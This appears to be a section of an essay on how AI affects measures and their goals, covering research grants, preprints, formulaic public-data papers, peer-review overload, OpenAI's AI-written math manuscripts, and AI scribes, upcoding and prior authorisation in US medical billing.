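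Gross and Bergstrom also give two examples of funders that tried to save applicants' time. In 2014 Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council halved the length of its application form, and researchers spent more time on their applications. Two divisions of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) replaced two competitions a year with one two-stage competition, but the total workload hardly changed. Gross and Bergstrom call these examples anecdotes, and an unfamiliar form may take longer at first. Still, the model would lead us to expect similar results if AI made applications easier to write.

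### How much competition is best

Some competition is useful because it makes people work harder and keeps talented people in the profession. In Braganza's simulation of 100 competitors, the best amount of competition depends on the proxy. Like Gibbons, he describes the proxy by its angle to the goal. A perfect proxy has an angle of 0 degrees, and at 90 degrees people can raise the proxy without serving the goal at all. The angle can also exceed 90 degrees. The intensity of competition is the share of people whose low scores put them at risk of losing their place.

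With a perfect proxy or one at 45 degrees, performance on the goal over the first 100 rounds is highest when about 60% of people are at risk. Below that level people make less effort, and well above it many see no hope and stop trying. With a proxy at 90 degrees, performance on the goal is highest under much weaker competition. Performance on the proxy still peaks at about 60%, so a manager who trusted the proxy would make people compete far too hard. Over 10,000 rounds, with a 45-degree proxy and people who also care about the goal, performance on the goal is highest when only about 20% are at risk.

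Intense competition also discourages people whose way of working mostly serves the goal. They are among the first to give up, even if they are talented, because they have to work harder to reach the same score.

AI could affect both parts of Braganza's simulation, although he did not model it. If more people apply for the same number of grants, a larger share of them lose. If AI makes it easier to produce impressive proposals without good research behind them, the angle widens and the best level of competition falls. A funder would then need to reduce competition just as it was increasing. Braganza's percentages come from an illustrative simulation, so a funder can't use them to set its success rate.

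### More applications for the same money

*AI agents pose existential threat to research funding*, from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), reports that grant applications to 12 funders rose 57% between the launch of ChatGPT and late 2025. *AI won't fix a broken system* (Requarth, 2026) puts the success rate at UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, at around 19%. If applications to a funder with that rate rose 57% and it made no more awards, the rate would fall to about 12%. The success rate in some calls under Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, has been as low as 2%, though Science|Business' *Surge in proposals coincides with rising use of generative AI tools* reports that AI is not the only cause.

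*Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape* (Future Campus, 2026) describes its author's use of AI to write a grant proposal based on an idea from one of their own failed applications. With little intellectual input and about twenty extra prompts for minor improvements, AI produced a proposal that might win funding. The author foresees a spiral in which falling success rates lead desperate researchers to apply even more often.

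The extra applications would still be worthwhile if they brought funders better ideas. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of AI in the abstracts of proposals to the NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The sample was 5,700 confidential proposals from 2021 to 2025 and 131,000 awards, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026). The researchers compared proposals by the same scientist, so differences in ability between scientists do not explain the results.

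Funded grants with a lot of AI text (the 75th percentile) ranked 4 to 5 percentile points lower for distinctiveness than those with little (the 25th percentile), meaning they were closer to what the agency had funded the year before. At the NIH, proposals with more AI text were also about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded, and the resulting grants led to about 5% more papers, but no significant increase in the number of highly cited papers. In the NSF data, AI text was not linked to either funding success or output.

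Qian and colleagues tested whether AI had only made the proposals' wording more alike by having a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021. The distinctiveness scores barely changed, which suggests that the ideas themselves had become more similar. But the differences could also arise because scientists use AI more for their safer projects, and Qian and colleagues do not claim that AI caused them. The higher success rate at the NIH is also little evidence of a benefit to science, because the budget is fixed and funding one applicant leaves less money for others.

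If proposals keep getting more alike, reviewers will have fewer differences to judge them by. In Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*, James Wilsdon and Geraint Rees predict that funders will have to make largely arbitrary choices. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, a little arbitrariness saves effort, which is part of the case for grant lotteries, but too much would waste money on poor projects.

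### More papers, and writing that reveals less

Preprint servers, where scientists post papers before journal review, have no fixed number of places, so a new paper displaces no other, though it competes for readers' attention and its author will compete for jobs. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints posted on three servers between January 2018 and June 2024. They searched the abstracts for word patterns typical of AI and dated each author's adoption of AI from the first abstract that contained them. They then compared adopters' output before and after that date with that of similar authors who had not adopted AI.

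Adoption was associated with 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on the biology server bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN, which covers social science. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained the most, between 43% and 89% depending on the server, compared with 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Much of the saving therefore seems to go to people who have to write in a second language, which benefits science even if each paper is no better.

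Kusumegi and colleagues also examined whether writing style still indicates merit. They measured complexity by the length of words and sentences, and merit by whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal.

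A reader who knew that AI had helped with a paper could therefore treat elaborate prose as a warning, but other readers can learn much less from style than they used to. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that reviewers will rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, and outsiders would then lose some of what they have gained from AI. Employers on Freelancer.com similarly began to rely on work histories.

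None of this shows that AI made anyone's research worse. Scientists whose papers would have been weak anyway may use AI more. The gain in output is also uncertain, because an author's adoption of AI can only be recorded in a month when they post a paper, so a busy period can look like an effect of AI. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Their data also predate AI that can carry out much of the research.

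### Successful scientists and crowded topics

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied a longer period and mostly older kinds of AI in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, published in *Nature* in 2026. They used a language model to identify papers that apply AI among 41.3 million published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

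Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by placing each paper in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together, then comparing how widely samples of papers were spread. AI papers were spread 4.63% less widely than others. Papers that cited the same AI paper also engaged with one another 22% less than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues attribute the concentration of topics mainly to the availability of data, since AI is most useful for questions on which scientists already have a lot of data. Scientists may therefore study the origins of many natural phenomena less, because data on them are scarce.

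Scientists can't all receive five times the average number of citations. Some of the advantage may also arise because scientists who adopt new methods would have been cited more anyway, although it persisted when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers. They say they cannot fully establish that AI caused it.

The narrowing was also measured by comparing AI papers with other papers, and AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total. If scientists wrote them in addition to their other work, science as a whole would cover at least as much ground as before. It would narrow only if scientists abandoned other topics, which this comparison cannot show. Hao and colleagues add that some overlap is useful because it helps scientists replicate results and turn them into practical solutions.

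Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, reach a more favourable conclusion from over a million publications. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to be in the top tenth for creativity, which they measured by combining novelty with citations. That is a large difference, since only about one paper in ten can rank there. Papers that applied existing AI tools did best at combining known ideas in new ways, while papers that adapted AI to a particular problem introduced more new concepts. However, AI has been a fashionable subject, which may have raised these papers' citations regardless of merit.

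Both findings could be right, since a paper can combine ideas in an unusual way and still join a crowded topic. Kusumegi and colleagues also found that adopters read somewhat more widely. They were 12% more likely to cite books, and cited newer and slightly less famous work. A university that counts papers and citations would reward AI users in any of these cases, and would need other evidence to learn whether researchers in their field were exploring less.

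### Formulaic papers from public data

The evidence of harm is stronger for papers that need little except a dataset and a template. Tulsi Suchak, Matt Spick and colleagues (2025) searched for papers that used NHANES, a public survey of Americans' health and nutrition, to link a single factor to a single disease. They found an average of 4 a year from 2014 to 2021, but 190 between January and early October 2024. Many used only some of the available years or participants without a clear reason, which suggests that the authors had tried several analyses and reported one that showed a link. When Suchak and colleagues corrected the depression results for the number of associations tested, fewer than half remained statistically significant.

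A simple calculation shows how easier analysis can produce such results. Suppose a scientist tests 100 links that theory suggests, of which 20 are real. If each test detects a real link 80% of the time and reports a link where none exists 5% of the time, she finds 16 real links and 4 false ones. Now suppose software tests 1,000 pairs of variables, of which 20 have a real link. At the same rates, it also finds 16 real links, but it reports 49 false ones. The number of publishable findings has more than tripled, from 20 to 65, and all the additional ones are false.

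Later in 2025, Spick and colleagues reported more than 400 NHANES papers that largely repeated associations others had already published. They also showed that chatbots could rewrite such a paper well enough to pass plagiarism checks. In these studies, the researchers mostly inferred AI use from the papers' timing and style. The number of formulaic papers began to rise in 2022, before ChatGPT was widely available, so paper mills and publication bonuses probably explain part of the increase.

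Public data are still valuable because anyone can repeat an analysis of NHANES. AI could also test all the pairs of variables at once, correct for multiple comparisons and publish all the results in one paper. The harm comes from rewarding each association as a separate discovery.

### When claims outrun checking

Whether reviewers can tell sound papers from unsound ones depends partly on how many they receive. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model a journal or conference that properly checks a share *q* of papers and judges the rest by appearances. Once papers take more work to check than reviewers can do, *q* falls in proportion. The correlation between a paper's score and its true merit is then

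*ρ* = 1/√(1 + (1 − *q*)²*r*)

where *r* compares the variance of the errors that appearances cause with the variance of merit. Suppose the two variances are equal and reviewers can just check everything, so *ρ* is 1. If submissions double, it falls to 0.89, and if they quadruple, to 0.80. In a mature field where papers differ little in merit and *r* is 4, the figures are 0.71 and 0.55.

Authors can lose their incentive to do sound research while the scores still look good. Authors in the model divide their effort between sound research and polishing, and they put more into research until its marginal return falls to (1 − *q*)*γ*, where *γ* is the return on polishing when nobody checks. Suppose the return on research starts at 2 and falls steadily to zero as an author moves all her effort into it. If reviewers check half the papers and *γ* is 2, she divides her effort equally between the two.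 If AI doubles *γ*, she puts all of it into polishing. The formula for *ρ* still gives 0.89 because it leaves out how authors respond.

You et al. regard such a collapse as the default outcome if submissions keep growing and checking capacity does not. The model omits some restraints on authors, such as the damage to their reputation when other scientists try to build on a result and fail. It also implies that AI can prevent the collapse by doing more of the checking. You et al. therefore favour tools that do such checking, such as those that test whether a paper's code matches its text, over tools that learn to predict reviewers' scores, which would produce more scores without more checking.

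The organisers of ICLR 2025 tried a more modest use of AI. Nitya Thakkar, Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) describe a randomised trial in which a program offered feedback on more than 20,000 reviews. It flagged vague comments, possible misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks, and reviewers were free to ignore it. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, adding an average of 80 words. In a blind comparison, researchers found the revised reviews more informative than the originals. Authors and reviewers also had longer discussions when the reviewer had been assigned to receive feedback.

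Length is a poor proxy for the quality of a review, especially now that AI can lengthen any text, so the blind comparison is better evidence. It shows that AI can help reviewers explain themselves. It does not show whether the conference accepted better papers as a result, and the software did not verify the papers' findings. You and colleagues cite an experiment at another conference, NeurIPS 2024, in which an AI assistant helped authors comply with a checklist, but authors could fool it with invented justifications.

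### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In mathematics, AI makes both writing and checking less work. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made at least partial progress on roughly one in eleven. Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

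The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in November that about 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by strict logical rules. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. More papers of this kind easily pass the test from Tullock's contest, because they hardly add to reviewers' work and they give mathematicians answers to questions they had been asking.

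The other 55%, about 400 manuscripts, need human readers. If each took a specialist two weeks, checking them all would take about 15 years of work. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three for errors less than 24 hours after release. These withdrawals can't be used to estimate the error rate, because hardly anyone could have read more than a few of the manuscripts by then. OpenAI had warned that results without formal proofs might contain mistakes.

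Few other sciences can make checking this easy. A computer can verify every step of a proof, but it can't confirm from a manuscript that a chemist's reaction worked or that patients in a trial took their pills.

### Are solved problems the goal of mathematics?

In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they argued that solving them is a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark.

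This is a claim about causes, like Manheim and Garrabrant's example of exam technique. Famous problems used to be good targets because people could rarely solve one without developing ideas that helped elsewhere. If a machine can solve them another way, solutions may become much more common without a matching growth in mathematicians' understanding. Students may also lose problems they would have learned from.

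Mathematicians had already criticised OpenAI on different grounds, accusing it of breaching academic norms in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (August 2026). The company replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of its results and met the standards expected of human mathematicians. This reply does not address the medallists' criticism, because they were not disputing the correctness of AI's solutions.

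Some results are valuable before anyone understands them, and in those cases the solution is much closer to being the goal. Biologists can use the protein structures that the AI system AlphaFold predicts without knowing how it arrived at them, and an engineer can rely on a theorem that guarantees an algorithm will work without understanding its proof.

Understanding can also come later, as others improve on the first proof. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Many mathematicians complained that the proof explained little. Two decades later another team found a simpler proof with 633 cases, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version verified by a proof checker.

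However, many mathematicians gave that proof their attention for decades, while OpenAI's 372 results arrived on one day and have to share mathematicians' attention. Mathematicians also can't examine the unreleased model to see how it found its ideas. If they are using methods from the manuscripts on other problems in a few years, the release will have added to understanding as well as to the number of solved problems.

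## Medical billing: when both sides automate

Hospitals that use AI send American health insurers more and longer documents. Unlike mathematicians, who can't read proofs as fast as OpenAI's model writes them, insurers have their own software to read, question and reduce the bills.

Patients and employers want a billing system that pays for the care people need and costs little to run. Insurers can't observe the care directly, so they pay according to billing codes that indicate how complex it was.

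### How a conversation becomes a code

Under fee-for-service insurance, insurers pay doctors for each visit. A visit by an established patient is billed at one of five levels, each with its own code. Since 2021 the level has depended on how complex the doctor's decisions were or how long the visit took. Each code is worth a number of relative value units. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, multiplies that number by a set dollar amount. For a hospital stay, insurers usually pay a fixed sum that depends on the diagnosis. A secondary diagnosis such as anaemia can move the stay into a better-paid tier.

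In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers a fixed amount for each member, adjusted by a risk score based on the member's recorded diagnoses. More diagnoses therefore raise the insurer's income, even if the insurer still pays its doctors by the visit (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, *Policy brief*, 2025). The same insurer can earn more when a doctor records extra diagnoses but have to pay more when the doctor bills the visit at a higher code.

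An AI scribe listens to the visit and drafts the note, which the doctor is supposed to check and sign. The note has to justify the billing code, so a fuller note can support a higher-paying one. Some scribes also suggest codes, and other software searches records and laboratory results for diagnoses the hospital could add.

Suppose a doctor starts using an AI scribe, and a visit by a woman with diabetes that used to bring in $100 now brings in $130. The doctor may have used the time saved on typing to look at her kidney results and change her medication, which is extra care. He may have always done this without writing it down, and the scribe now records it. Or the scribe may have added a kidney disease that nobody considered, based on one borderline test, which is inflated coding. The insurer sees a $30 increase in each case. The patient benefits from the extra care, but fuller recording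 alone does nothing for her health, and inflated coding leaves a doubtful diagnosis in her record.

Recording complications more fully can also raise spending without making payments fairer. If doctors used to bill the $130 code only for patients with obvious complications, its price probably reflects how much work those patients needed. The newly recorded cases are likely to be milder, so the code is a less valid measure of work at the margin than on average, much as with the extra adenomas that AI finds. *Administrative AI* (2026), a Peterson Health Technology Institute report on a workshop with insurers, hospitals and technology companies, warns that more intensive coding would raise costs even if every code were accurate.

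### What happened at one university health system

The most careful study of scribes and billing comes from the University of California San Francisco (UCSF). *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.2 million outpatient visits to 1,565 physicians between January 2023 and April 2025. Physicians chose whether and when to start using a scribe, and 698 did so during that time. UCSF did not require them to see more patients in return.

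The researchers used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change among adopters with the change among other physicians over the same weeks. If a new coding rule raises everyone's billing, for example, the comparison removes that rise. The comparison can mislead if the adopters were already on a different trend, but the two groups had moved in parallel before adoption.

| Outcome | Change with a scribe | 95% confidence interval |
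|---|---|---|
| Value units per visit | +0.04 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| Value units per week | +1.81 | 0.86 to 2.75 |
| Visits per week | +0.80 | 0.05 to 1.56 |

At Medicare's 2025 rates, 1.81 units a week come to $3,044 a year for each physician. The share of claims that insurers denied did not change.

Most of that money probably came from additional visits. Physicians in the sample averaged about 7 visits a week, so 0.04 units per visit would add only about 0.3 units a week. Even a physician with 15 visits would gain just 0.6 units, a third of the total. This split is rough because the estimate for visits is imprecise, but it suggests that higher codes accounted for a fairly small share of the increase at UCSF.

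Holmgren and colleagues could not tell whether the additional units reflected more clinical services, more accurate coding or inflated coding. Billing records also don't show whether an extra visit shortened somebody's wait or was an unnecessary follow-up. Physicians who planned to expand their practices may also have been more eager to get a scribe. The steady denial rate is only weak evidence that the codes were accurate, since an insurer can accept a claim and pay less for it. The data end six months before Cigna, a large insurer, introduced a policy of doing this.

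Vendors advertise much larger gains. PHTI cites a health system where income rose by $1,004 per clinician per month with the Suki scribe, about four times the UCSF figure. Axios' *AI's unintended consequences* (2026) notes that companies first marketed scribes as saving doctors time and now also market them as raising revenue. A hospital that chooses a scribe to raise revenue may well get more intensive coding than UCSF did.

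### Two interested parties read the bills

In March 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), a federation of insurers that pay hospitals' bills, published an estimate that AI might have added about $2.3 billion to health spending. Blue Health Intelligence, the data company behind the estimate, operates under BCBSA's licence. BCBSA's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* divides the total into $663 million for inpatient care, which "may be tied" to AI coding tools, and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care, which may be linked to "more aggressive coding practices".

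*Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) reports that between spring 2022 and early 2025, the share of inpatient stays that hospitals coded as complex rose by 13.1 percentage points in the tenth of hospitals where it grew most, and by 4.2 points in the rest. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first group was chosen for its fast growth. Those hospitals also started lower, at 46.8% compared with 51.2%, so some of them may have been catching up.

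Wennberg and colleagues looked more closely at anaemia from blood loss after childbirth. At the hospitals where this diagnosis grew most, it rose from 4.0% of maternity admissions to 12.3%, while blood transfusions rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. At the other hospitals, the diagnosis rose from 7.9% to 8.2%. Catching up with those hospitals could explain a rise to about 8%, but it poorly explains the further rise to 12.3%.

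One insurer then audited maternity cases at a hospital system where the share with this diagnosis had jumped from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years. Fewer than a fifth of the cases it checked met the clinical criteria. This is the best evidence of inflated coding in the analysis, because the insurer compared the codes with patients' charts. But the audit was not independent, and the insurer chose one of the most extreme hospital systems in the country.

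A missing transfusion is weaker evidence. Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association points out in its *Payer study* (2026) that doctors often treat this anaemia with iron or monitor it, so the diagnosis can be correct without a transfusion. The estimate of added spending also counts any real increase in sickness as coding intensity, because Wennberg and colleagues compared actual costs with what they would have been if the share of complex stays had not changed.

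None of this evidence shows how much AI contributed. Wennberg and colleagues rely on the fact that codes rose while hospitals were buying AI, but they also cite earlier research that found hospital coding rising well before generative AI. BCBSA describes one hospital whose complexity rating rose by 6.7% after it announced a switch to AI, compared with 0.9% elsewhere in the state, but a single hospital could differ for many reasons.

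A newer BCBSA analysis puts the added cost to its member insurers at $942 million between 2023 and 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) reports that about 70% of this came from secondary diagnoses, some of which software can derive from a single laboratory value. In Muoio's *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (2026), Razia Hashmi, BCBSA's vice president of clinical affairs, allowed that there may be "an element of correct coding" but thought inflated coding more likely.

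The data company Trilliant Health found a similar rise in codes but interpreted it in the opposite way. Its study, *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing*, examined six large health systems that had announced they were using scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits with one of the two highest codes rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by 12 to 20 points for new ones. The company thinks doctors used to code too low and software follows the rules more consistently. Its research chief, Allison Oakes, says in Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* that its main customers are generally hospitals and health systems.

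Trilliant's study can't show that scribes caused the rise. It has no comparison group, scribes were not yet common for much of the period, and the coding rules changed partway through. In earlier work on physicians' offices in general, Trilliant found that the share of visits with the second-highest code for established patients rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023, so much of the increase at the six systems might have happened without scribes.

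The company also argues that fraud on this scale would need a conspiracy among unrelated health systems or their suppliers. That may be true, but coding can drift upwards without fraud. Software that searches records only for missing diagnoses will correct omissions but not exaggerations. If every hospital buys such software for the same financial reason, coding will rise at all of them.

The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the claims about AI unsubstantiated. It attributes higher codes to an ageing population, more chronic disease, new coding rules and the movement of simpler cases out of hospitals. It cites as evidence a rise of about 5% in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024. But hospitals' own codes determine that index, so it would also rise if coding were inflated. Ageing is also unlikely to explain why the rate of anaemia among new mothers at some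 hospitals tripled within three years.

The association's claim about insurers' motives is better supported. It says that insurers describe their members as sick when the government is paying but as healthy when a hospital sends a bill. It cites an estimate by Medicare's advisory commission that more intensive coding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage insurers.

In private, the two sides seem to disagree less about the facts. Trang (2026) quotes Caroline Pearson, who runs PHTI, as saying that the investors, insurers and hospitals at its workshop all accepted that scribes raise coding intensity. They still disagree about whether the higher codes are justified.

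### How the gains cancel

Insurers can respond to rising codes by downcoding, or paying a claim as if it had a lower code. In October 2025 Cigna began automatically lowering many claims at the two highest levels by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one. Dai and colleagues report similar reviews by Aetna Better Health. A rule like this catches some inflated claims, but it also gives doctors a stronger reason to document everything and therefore to buy better scribes. The hospital association complains that insurers often downcode without reading the records and then reverse many of the cuts on appeal. PHTI reports that several insurers have paused, delayed or withdrawn such policies after opposition from doctors and state regulators.

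In Medicare Advantage, the government can respond by changing the formula for risk scores. It already reduces payments to account for intensive coding, and Dai and colleagues expect larger reductions if AI adds more diagnoses. Commercial insurers can similarly lower the basic fee for every visit when contracts come up for renewal.

In an invented example, ten practices each have 1,000 visits a year. An ordinary visit pays $100 and a complex one $130, and each practice codes 40% of visits as complex. Nine practices buy AI, which raises the share of visits they code as complex to 60% without changing the care. The insurer then cuts all fees by 4.6% to return its total spending to the original level, so the practice without AI earns 4.6% less for the same work.

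| | Income of a practice with AI | Income of the practice without AI | Insurer's total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | – | $112,000 | $1,120,000 |
| Nine practices adopt AI | $118,000 | $112,000 | $1,174,000 |
| The insurer cuts fees | $112,570 | $106,850 | $1,120,000 |

If the software costs $3,000 a year, the nine adopters end up about $2,400 worse off than before anyone had it. The tenth practice, which has changed nothing, loses about $5,150. It now has good reason to buy the software too, since its income would rise to $112,000 after a further fee cut, or $109,000 after paying for the software. All ten practices then spend $3,000 a year for no gain in income. The insurer gains nothing either, and has to pay for whatever software and staff it used to detect the change.

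As in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, a uniform correction works only if everyone's codes have risen equally. PHTI says the practices and hospitals without AI tend to be smaller, independent and more rural. Dai and colleagues add that late adopters may miss the temporary gain and start from the lower fees.

The example assumes that the insurer can recover every dollar. Where it can't, the costs reach patients and employers through higher premiums, and patients who pay a percentage of each bill also pay more out of pocket. AJMC (2026) reports a survey in which actuaries at 27 health plans ranked AI tools that raise providers' revenue as the leading cause of rising costs for 2027. Actuaries who work for insurers may be inclined to blame hospitals, but they also set premiums, so their forecast can raise what people pay before anyone knows whether it is right.

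### What doctors get from a scribe

The ten practices would do better to ban a scribe that only raised codes, but scribes also take over work that doctors dislike. *Large Language Models in Surgery*, a 2026 review, describes a study at several health systems in which the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% within 30 days of starting to use a scribe. The mental effort of writing notes fell by 2.64 points on a ten-point scale, and clinicians spent 0.9 hours less on notes after work. The study compared clinicians before and after adoption, so the improvements may partly reflect enthusiasm for a new tool, and 30 days is too short to show whether they last.

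Other estimates of the time saved are much smaller. PHTI's 2026 report estimates a saving of about two hours per physician per year, and PHTI's *Adoption of AI in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025) found little evidence that scribes created spare capacity by shortening documentation. Doctors might still feel better because they can look at the patient instead of typing, even if they finish at about the same time.

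When one doctor gets this relief, it takes nothing from other doctors, whereas one practice's higher codes eventually lower the fees of the rest. In the example, a scribe is still worth $3,000 to a practice if it spares the doctors enough work, even after the insurer has taken back all the extra billing. Patients could also gain if less exhausted doctors make fewer mistakes or stay in the profession longer, but the burnout study measured neither. Dai and colleagues also suggest that a fuller record of chronic illness might lead to earlier treatment.

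### Automated requests and automated refusals

Insurers and doctors also use AI on each other in prior authorisation, where a doctor must get the insurer's approval before a patient can receive certain treatments or drugs. Prior authorisation can prevent wasteful care, and PHTI cites estimates that it reduces medical and drug spending by up to 5%. It also delays useful care. In an American Medical Association survey quoted in ENTtoday's *The Battle of the Bots Comes to Prior Authorization*, 26% of physicians said prior authorisation had led to a serious adverse event for one of their patients.

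Doctors can now use AI to draft requests and appeals, while insurers use it to sort and assess them. Participants at PHTI's January 2026 workshop gave several accounts of "bot wars", in which automated exchanges multiply the number of messages about a single request. PHTI found no evidence yet that AI had lowered the average cost per claim once the price of the software was included.

One round of prior authorisation costs the insurer an estimated $40 to $50 and the doctor's side $20 to $30, for a total of $60 to $80. If AI halves these costs but a request now takes three rounds instead of one, the total rises to $90 to $120, even though each organisation could truthfully report that its cost per round had halved. PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* repeats forecasts that AI will save UnitedHealth, an insurer, nearly $1 billion in 2026 and HCA, a hospital company, about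 $400 million. Adding these savings together would overstate the saving to the health system if either company's gain came partly from imposing work or lower payments on others.

Easier appeals could still help patients. Only 12% of Medicare Advantage denials are appealed, but insurers reverse 82% of those. Of 1,000 denials, about 98 are overturned and 880 go unchallenged. The unchallenged ones are probably weaker cases on average, but if even a quarter of them were mistaken, 220 patients would have had good grounds for an appeal that nobody filed. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* notes that AI can help both patients and doctors write appeals. More appeals would show up in the insurer's figures as extra administration, even if many of them got patients treatment they should have had in the first place.

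A better use of AI would be to settle the request while the patient is still in the room. In an early pilot of its own product at the Cleveland Clinic, the health company Optum reported 88% fewer appeals and 68% fewer denials caused by missing information. Such systems work best when the problem is a missing document, and they can't settle a disagreement about whether a treatment is necessary. Insurers' rules also differ widely. Four large insurers together require prior authorisation for more than 5,000 procedures, but all four require it for only 3% of them.

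Pearson told Axios that AI could make these processes more efficient, but "no one has an incentive" to use it to remove friction. The insurers' trade group disputes this and says its members are simplifying prior authorisation.

### What would show whether patients gained?

Claims data can show that codes have risen but not why, and in April 2026 Pearson said that good data for 2025, when scribes spread widely, were still missing. To find out why, a health system could give scribes to a random half of its doctors. Independent coders could then read a sample of notes from both groups, listen to the recordings and assign their own codes without knowing what the hospital had billed or which doctors had a scribe. They would need to record both under-coding and over-coding. If doctors without scribes often coded too low and those with scribes coded correctly, Trilliant would be right about past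 under-coding. If the scribe group's codes were too high, BCBSA would be right about inflation, though each could be right about different diagnoses.

That would settle whether the codes are accurate, but an accurate code is still only a proxy for better care. The same experiment should therefore follow the patients whose conditions were recorded for the first time, to see whether more of them got treatment and whether their diabetes or blood pressure was better controlled a year later. It should also record how long patients waited for an appointment and what they paid, since additional visits could help some patients while higher codes cost all of them money.

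For prior authorisation, the most useful figures would be the time from a doctor's request to the start of treatment, how many patients gave up, and what happened to their health. Independent doctors could review a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed. They could also review a random sample of approvals, since AI-written requests may win approval for treatments that patients don't need. Medicare has begun testing AI-assisted prior authorisation for a few services in its traditional programme, which had not used prior authorisation before. If it published these figures alongside the money saved, they would show whether refusals mostly prevented wasteful treatment or treatment that patients needed.

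## Ways to keep a measure tied to its goal

Medicare could use better figures on prior authorisation to see whether patients were benefiting, but someone would still have to act on the findings. An institution whose measure no longer tracks its goal can change the measure, stop optimising for it, limit how far anyone can raise it, or check more of the high scores, though each remedy gives up some of what AI made easier.

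### Changing the measure

Obermeyer and colleagues proposed a single change of measure when they relabelled a health risk score to predict illness instead of cost. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out what would happen if a designer changed the proxy at regular intervals. At each review, the designer estimates how much the goal would gain if a little more of the budget went to each feature. They call this the feature's sensitivity:

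(∂*U*/∂*sᵢ*) / (∂*C*/∂*sᵢ*)

Here *U* is the goal, *C* is the use of resources and *sᵢ* is the amount of feature *i*. The designer puts the most sensitive features into the proxy until the next review. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that raising such a proxy also raises the goal, provided that the world stays close to its state at the review and the optimiser doesn't waste resources. An optimiser that would wreck a school's music teaching for a negligible gain in arithmetic breaks the second condition. The only safe choice is then to switch it off at once.

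Neth's example, in which the goal is the sum of happiness and beauty, shows why the speed of optimisation matters. Suppose an institution has pursued happiness for years and has 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty. Beauty is four times as sensitive, because a small increase in it takes a quarter of the resources that the same increase in happiness would. The reviewer therefore makes beauty the new target, and every year afterwards picks whichever feature is scarcer. In the table, the slow optimiser raises the target by half a unit a year, while the fast one takes each target to its limit before the next review.

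| | Goal with the slow optimiser | Goal with the fast optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 6 |
| After year 1 | 6.34 | 4.25 |
| After year 2 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| After year 3 | 6.62 | 4.25 |

The slow optimiser comes close to the best possible total of 6.64. The fast one swings between all beauty and all happiness, and leaves the institution worse off than if nobody had changed anything. The reviewer makes the same sensible choice each year in both cases.

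In general, reviewers have to check a proxy before the optimiser moves beyond the range in which the proxy is a good guide. If AI lets schools adapt to a test ten times faster, the ministry has to review the test ten times as often or find a way to slow the schools down. AI can help write new questions, but it can't shorten the wait to find out whether the last test was any good, because that depends on how well the children read as adults.

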